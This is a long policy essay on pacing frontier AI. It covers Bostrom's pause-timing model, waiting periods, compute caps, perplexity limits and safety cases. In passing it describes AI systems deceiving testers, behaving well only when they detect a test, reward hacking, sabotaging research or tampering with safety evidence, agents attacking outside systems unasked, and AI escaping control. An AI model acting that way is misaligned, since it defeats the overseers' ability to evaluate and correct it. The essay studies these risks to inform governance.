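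Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or ageing research would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonics already preserves people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Research on ageing has been slow, though he hopes AI short of superintelligence will speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause late, when the available AI would be most useful for medicine. Someone could equally take it as a reason to build narrow medical AI, or a predictor such as Bengio's, and leave superintelligence for later. The model can't be used to decide between these approaches, because it doesn't include the option of getting much of the medical benefit without the main risk.

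### Letting tests decide

A pause is more useful if developers learn something from it. In Bostrom's final model, they don't know their system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety research follows the same four stages as before, and the developers run a test each time it has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, the developers update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or continue.

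A single test can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one. A system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with a 95% risk passes 5%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the system is the safer one by 19. The same test barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because those systems pass 90% and 80% of the time.

When AGI is available immediately, developers whose system starts with a 1% risk launch after 1.4 years on average, and those starting at 99% launch after 8.9 years. Compared with choosing a fixed date in advance, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the average risk. People are still better off by Bostrom's measure, because developers launch sooner when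 the tests go well.

In this model, the system doesn't deceive its testers, and each test gives independent information. Either assumption could fail in practice. A system that recognises a test could behave well until launch, and several tests could share the blind spot that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A long run of passes would then be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom also notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result. A company that has already announced a release date may be unwilling to do so.

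### How a pause can backfire

The calculations assume that somebody can simply choose the launch date. In practice, a pause would require laws, treaties or voluntary restraint, and any of these could go badly. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. They fall into four groups.

| Problem | Examples |
|---|---|
| Development continues elsewhere | Work moves to less careful developers or countries; military projects are exempt; some countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating |
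| Politics becomes less favourable to safety | An early pause looks pointless; people ignore the warnings and nothing bad happens; governments notice AI's strategic value and race harder; some campaigners turn violent; AI companies unite against safety researchers |
| The rules do damage | Companies tick boxes instead of reducing risk; enforcement leads towards totalitarianism; a recession makes people more hostile to one another |
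| The timing goes wrong | The world spends longer exposed to existing dangers; chips and algorithms pile up; the pause never ends |

Bostrom calls these problems plausible but gives almost no evidence for them. His one supporting footnote describes how people might keep putting off a launch but gives no historical example.

There is evidence from elsewhere for some of these items. Countries do cheat on arms agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The estimates in the previous section suggest that a two-year pause could create a large overhang if algorithmic research continued, though other technologies offer no good example of an overhang. The attackers of autumn 2026 often used old models, so those attacks would still have been possible during a pause on new ones. It is less clear that newer models would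 have helped the victims, many of whom hadn't installed defences they already had.

Some evidence counts against the fear that unheeded warnings will discredit the people who give them. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. Developers carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet by late 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for slower progress. The claims about totalitarianism, recession and violent campaigners are harder to assess because Bostrom doesn't say how likely these outcomes are or how they compare with the risk of not pausing.

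A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that much of the list describes pauses that fail, whereas a successful pause would cover secret projects, chips and algorithms, and would end only when people agreed that it was safe to continue. This fairly answers someone who thinks a well-run pause would be harmful. But people deciding whether to campaign for a pause can't assume it will be well run, so they have to consider the failures too, along with possible benefits that Bostrom mentions, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign fails.

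The pause Bostrom prefers avoids many of these problems. The leading developer would use its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, without any new law or treaty. Such a pause can't become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bad rules and of work moving to the military. An international ban with good inspection might prevent the shift to military work, though Bostrom thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent.

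The leader would have little time to pause alone, because its rivals are only a few months behind. A pause of four months would cover Bostrom's first stage, in which the risk falls from 50% to 35%, and very little of the second. To get the full 1.3 years, the leader would need its closest rivals to stop as well. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

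## Slowing AI's part in building its successors: waiting periods and compute caps

The pauses in Bostrom's model begin once AGI is ready to launch. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue that pacing should start earlier, while AI is still only helping to build its successors. This has led to two fairly specific proposals. A waiting period would keep each new model out of capabilities research for a while after its training ends. A compute cap would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to such research.

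### How pacing became a live proposal

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison later reported 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

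The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signers wanted the world to have the ability to slow down, which they said it lacks, but they did not say when it should be used.

The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is one reason for wanting shared tools. Each company falls behind if it slows down alone and gets ahead if it keeps going while the others slow down, so each has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. Altman, who had argued in 2023 for reaching AGI early, said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

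In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought the incident could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable.

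Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because nobody could have made good use of the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Using them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

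This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, when researchers have something worth studying. The argument is convincing for alignment experiments but less so for laws and inspections. Companies could have started logging and auditing their use of computing power in 2023, and a slowdown would be easier to enforce now if they had.

Amodei proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating within and between democracies, and then seeking coordination with countries such as China. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Similarly, banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators and has since begun working with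 them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the heads of several other AI companies agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells them chips, disagreed.

### What a waiting period forbids

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Companies have for years used AI in routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

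He proposes the waiting period as a middle course between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capabilities research, but safety and security staff can use it. This gives safety researchers first use of each such model, as Wehner recommended.

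Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, which helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time to lose in such a close race.

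### How delay builds up over several generations

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with an older model. The resulting delay depends on how much slower they work with it than with the newer one.

Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and researchers using model 1 need eight months to build model 2. They then need four months for model 3, two for model 4, and so on. Now suppose they may not use any model for capabilities research until two months after it is finished. For the first two months after finishing model 1, they must use its predecessor and work half as fast. They do only one month's worth of work in that time, so they finish model 2 in month 9 instead of month 8.

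| Model | Completed without a wait | Completed with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| 4 | Month 14 | Month 17 | 3 months |
| 5 | Month 15 | Month 19 | 4 months |
| 6 | Month 15.5 | Month 20 | 4.5 months |

By model 5, the wait is longer than the time it would otherwise take to build the next model, so researchers do all the work on model 5 with model 3. The wait matters most at this stage, where models 5 and 6 take three months to arrive after model 4 instead of six weeks or less.

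If researchers finish waiting before they finish the next model, the time they lose is

time lost per model = wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

If a new model makes research only 20% faster, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by ten days. So a waiting period has little effect while AI improves in small steps, but a much larger one if AI starts improving explosively. It is mainly useful for slowing a takeoff, which fits Amodei's comparison to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

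In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. It pointed out that a wait also delays when an AI capable of sabotaging research starts work on its successor. If evaluators discovered after six months that a model was deceptive, the model would not yet have helped to build anything.

### Capping the computing power for capabilities research

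A company can also slow its progress by giving capabilities research fewer chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a way to do this that outsiders could check. Like Lifland, they work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and advocates slowing it.

The company would first log every job run on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and which models or data were involved. Since some chips are much faster than others, it would convert the hours into a common unit. It would then classify each job, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. Any work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made AI safer.

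Larsen and Dean give this example of a company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Blocking misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer use that the company feeds back into training, and it counts towards the capabilities total. That total falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the computing power taken from research would go to customers, so the company would keep earning money from its chips.

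The cap they propose is 15%. To see how much this might slow research, one can use a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a company cuts the computing power for capabilities research from 64% of its total to 15% and labour stays the same, progress falls to about 52% of its former rate. But the cap also covers the chips that AI workers run on, so labour would fall too. If it fell in the same proportion as computing power, progress would drop to about 23%. The true figure should lie between the two, since human researchers would carry on as before.

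Tadepalli also offers evidence that computing power matters more than METR's report on Anthropic suggests. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company will give its researchers more chips as they become more productive, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half. If so, a rule that restricts chips could affect more of the acceleration than a rule that restricts which model researchers use.

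Computing power for safety research may not have to come from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model in which a company can take it from customers instead and keep its capabilities research on schedule. In one version, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, extra safety research using computing power taken from customers lowered the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research brought it less than one percentage point lower.

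That result counts against pacing only if computing power turns into safety knowledge quickly enough. In Wehner's comparison, a shortage of chips held back safety research less than it held back capabilities research. If safety researchers mostly lack ideas and reliable tests, more chips will help them less than more time.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay each measure would produce. The figures for the waits and the pretraining delay come from Lifland, and the figure for the cap from Larsen and Dean.

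| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
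| 15% cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates come from a model of the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement. It takes the growth of computing power as given, at about 180% a year. In the model, AI adds to the labour that produces better algorithms and gets better at judging which experiments are worth running. Each policy slows progress by reducing an input to the loop.

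A waiting period only slightly reduces the quality of the AI labour, because the best permitted model is not far behind the newest. The delay is larger at the later milestone, as in the example with two-month waits, because by then several generations have passed and the loop has sped up.

The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect because algorithms keep improving during those six weeks. The training run starts later but produces a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. The delay also creates an overhang of unused algorithms, and he warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that China could steal them.

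The cap takes away much more. If computing power grows 180% a year, a company using 15% of its chips for capabilities research would need about 17 months to regain the computing power that 64% provides today. The estimated delay is somewhat shorter, presumably because people and existing models keep contributing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) point out that a cap slows progress immediately, while a wait has most of its effect later. They would like to use both, and narrowly prefer the cap if only one is possible.

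All these figures are very uncertain, and the estimates for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

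Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. But they used the same AI Futures model, so the agreement isn't evidence that the model is right.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slow to learn whether a good experimental score reflects anything useful in the real world. This moved the date when AI can outdo top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a bigger change than any of the policies in the table would make. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are also unsure how much automating AI research would speed up progress. If the feedback loop is weaker than the AI Futures Project believes, there is more time even without a waiting period, and adding one gains less because each new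 model would have added little to research.

### Hidden and misclassified work

A company could evade either rule by doing forbidden work on chips that the auditors don't know about. Lifland argues that this applies to waiting periods as much as to caps, since enforcing a wait means checking that no chip in the company is running the new model for capabilities research. The company could also let an outside firm do research with the model and bring back the results, or use a competitor's latest model. He therefore thinks nearly every form of pacing needs audited records of computing power.

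A company could also describe capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean would require each disclosure to describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as harmless, chosen in proportion to the computing power they used. If 5% of that computing power really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include a disguised project about 79% of the time, and two samples about 95% of the time. An auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, which might be hard when the same software can run both safety and capabilities experiments.

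On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would weaken the cap but leave most of the cut in place. Dean and Larsen also want companies to make these disclosures in documents, such as financial reports, where false statements carry legal penalties.

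Another way to deal with disguised work is to make it public. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in August that companies could spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, and a company would have little reason to hide capabilities research in a category whose results its rivals could read. The drawback is that developers in other countries and anyone looking for ways around a model's safeguards could read them too.

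California's SB 27 shows how hard it is to write such rules. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December with the support of the state's attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. From April 2027 it would impose a compute cap and a waiting period on the largest developers, though it doesn't yet specify how strict either would be. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and say they have advised one of its sponsors, but they list serious weaknesses.

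The worst loophole is an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model just under that limit would match one trained nine months earlier with nearly four times as much computing power. Researchers could use the new small model immediately instead of waiting for the new large one. Independent checks on how companies use their computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, each company would choose how to measure its own use, and the regulator could not audit it.

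Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB* despite the risk that officials will apply it badly or too aggressively. A year earlier that risk would have put him off, but he now thinks there is too little time to wait for something better.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. This is probably why Anthropic chose a waiting period of 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

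The AI Futures estimates suggest that a company that adopted the longer wait alone would reach full automation of AI research about two months later than otherwise, which could erase most of a lead of a few months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The critics' argument that 14 days achieves very little is therefore also a reason to think Anthropic could wait longer without losing too much time, though probably not for the full 90 days.

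Rules for the whole industry would remove this problem within one country. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Audited disclosures would also help before any law passed, because a company could see how much its rivals were spending on capabilities research and slow down when they did.

Competition from China is a harder problem, since American law can't make Chinese companies slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that pacing would not give up the main American advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose American companies have nine units of computing power and Chinese companies have one. If the Americans use 15% of theirs for capabilities research and the Chinese use 64%, the Americans still have about twice as much computing power for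 that research.

Parrack considers whether China could pool its chips while the United States could not. In the example, five equal American companies would each have 0.27 units for capabilities research, while a single Chinese project would have 0.64. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

Slower American progress should also slow Chinese developers somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that these developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. But copying is most useful to a developer that is behind, so slower American progress wouldn't hold back one that had already caught up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That supports a slowdown of months,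 but one of several years would probably need an agreement with China.

### Whether the time gained is enough

Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI takes six more generations to escape human control and all progress stops during the waits, they delay the escape by a total of 84 days. The delay would probably be shorter, because research would continue with older models. Gould and Bostock conclude that even a 60-day wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

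Bostrom's rates of safety progress after AGI becomes possible give a rough idea of how much the extra time might reduce risk. If the risk starts at 50%, two extra weeks would lower it to about 48%, two months to about 41%, and a year to about 28%. These figures are optimistic for pacing because they assume that people use the time well, and because much of the delay would come before AGI, when Bostrom expects slower safety progress.

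How much delay is enough depends partly on why AI is dangerous. Amodei thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz says this view relies on operational excellence and moderate caution, and doubts that these will be enough for superintelligence. A delay of a few months could prevent many accidents if most of them come from weak security, poor monitoring and rushed tests. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes are a good example of this kind of prevention. But if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, a few months of better security won't solve that problem.

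Larsen and Dean accept that even the year gained from a 15% cap would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. The AI Futures Project supports the 14-day wait for a similar reason, since it lets a company practise a method that regulators could later extend. But companies may not have long to practise. In December, the project's forecasters gave various dates in 2027 as the most likely time for AI to match the best human AI researchers. The earliest was in May, a month after California's rules would begin.

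## Tying each capability step to a safety milestone

Waiting periods and compute caps slow AI development whether or not anyone learns more about safety in the meantime. Another approach lets capabilities grow only when safety work has caught up, as the careful developer did in the earlier example of two kinds of research at different speeds. The hard parts are measuring capability, measuring whether people understand and can control what they have built, and making a company stop when capability has outpaced understanding and control.

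### What became of the first scaling policies

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause. It described the safeguards for the next level or two in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

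On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

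The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare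 that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The threshold for automated research in the February version, which Anthropic has since amended three times, could be just as ambiguous. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. If the earlier rate was similar to that of 2018 to 2024, this puts the company close to the threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the company could be well below or well above it.

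Events since February suggest that a company can sometimes pause on its own. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders say they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. Promising to stop for as long as the safety work takes is much harder when rivals are only a few months behind.

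### Pachocki's proposal and what loss measures

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw language model predicts text. Developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

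During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a text. Its loss on each fragment is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Suppose the next three fragments are ones to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its average loss is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

A model that correctly predicted every fragment with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 2.15, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely fragments.

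OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI calculates loss in the usual way, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%. These probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 fragments, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. Pachocki expects the next abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

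Pachocki likes this measure because it reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number and, unlike a test score, doesn't reach a ceiling once models can answer every question. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

Loss can also show that progress is speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. From there, the next range is 2.5 to 4 months away at the recent rate, but would be about 18 to 28 months away at the old one.

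The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because a limit of 0.70 might stop harmless models or might come after dangerous abilities had appeared.

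### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published his own company's figures. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool. According to a Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude Fable 5.2 has 0.237, and the best model Anthropic was using internally in November had 0.225. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own code.

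Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. He illustrates this with four OpenAI models scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

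A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on loss would have done very little in those years. It would do more now that pretraining is improving again.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss as soon as it meets a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler methods include changing the last part of pretraining or training the model to do something other than predict the next fragment. Since customers don't pay for a low loss, a bad score costs the company nothing. To make a finished model score poorly, by contrast,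 the company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the obvious tricks by reading the training code and giving the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. It would be harder to decide whether a company that adopts a new training method is cheating or just doing research.

The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to give a smaller pretrained model much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks in reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by bad means. He reports that in automated audits of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable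 5.2.

That evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed. The comparison also leaves out the case that worries him, a small model given unusually heavy reinforcement learning. And stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will get stronger too. This is reasonable, but it still leaves the problem of whether to trust a monitor built in the same way as the model it watches.

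The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily assemble one set of test material for everyone. Even then, two models with the same loss on it might differ in other abilities, because *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between losses on different tasks depends mostly on the training data and on how the model splits text into tokens.

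Like other kinds of pause, a limit on loss would let unused algorithms accumulate unless it also restricted pretraining research. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They think even a short delay is worthwhile, and that once developers have accepted one common limit, people can improve it and add others. They want a reasonable third party to decide whether companies have complied.

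### Measuring finished models, or the computing power behind them

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the general ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research people still direct. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed could test each new model during his proposed waiting period, before the company used it in its research.

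For general ability, he suggests an index such as Epoch AI's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With *D* at 150 and *s* at 0.1 (both invented), a model with a capability of 140 would score 27% and one at 160 would score 73%. Because every test is on the same scale, evaluators can replace old tests with harder ones and needn't give every test to every model. Lifland and colleagues suggest including private tests, so that companies can't train for them.

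The drawback of measuring a finished model is that by then thieves can steal it and the company may already be using it. A limit on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, could apply before training begins. Several laws already use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models need special precautions.

Training compute is becoming a much less useful measure. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even without slowing its research.

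If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, keeping the permitted capability constant would require lowering a limit of 10^26 operations to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. This doesn't count against the compute caps described earlier, because those cover all the chips a company uses for capabilities research. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning.

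### Safety cases and Westover's objections

All of these measures describe how capable a model is or what went into it. A safety case instead requires the developer to give a structured argument that its model will not cause unacceptable harm. Outside auditors judge the argument, and if they reject it, development stops until the developer has dealt with their concerns.

Anthropic's policy gives some idea of what such an argument might contain. To show that a model won't sabotage the company's research, a developer might at first need to show only that the model can't do lasting damage unnoticed. Once models can do that, the developer has to rely on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. Later, AI may do much of the research behind the safety case, and the developer then has to consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

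Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this approach slows development too late. Someone driving towards a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to brake, even if they know exactly where it is, because the car may take longer to stop than expected. Similarly, if governments took six months to agree on a limit, OpenAI's loss would fall at the recent rate from 0.73 to about 0.65, past the range that Pachocki is watching. Westover adds that a company shows rivals it is serious by slowing down now, while they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later.

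Safety cases also don't prevent the theft of ideas. A company could discover the algorithms that make a dangerous model possible without releasing or even building one. Westover thinks AI companies' security is too poor to keep those discoveries from a determined government. A safety case could cover theft of the model itself, as Anthropic's recommendations do, but an argument about a particular model is a poor way to control what its developer's researchers know.

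The most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal bad behaviour, much as Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Anthropic's experience with its biological tests supports Westover. If a company can't tell whether its own model has crossed a fairly specific threshold, an outside auditor will find it even harder to judge whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

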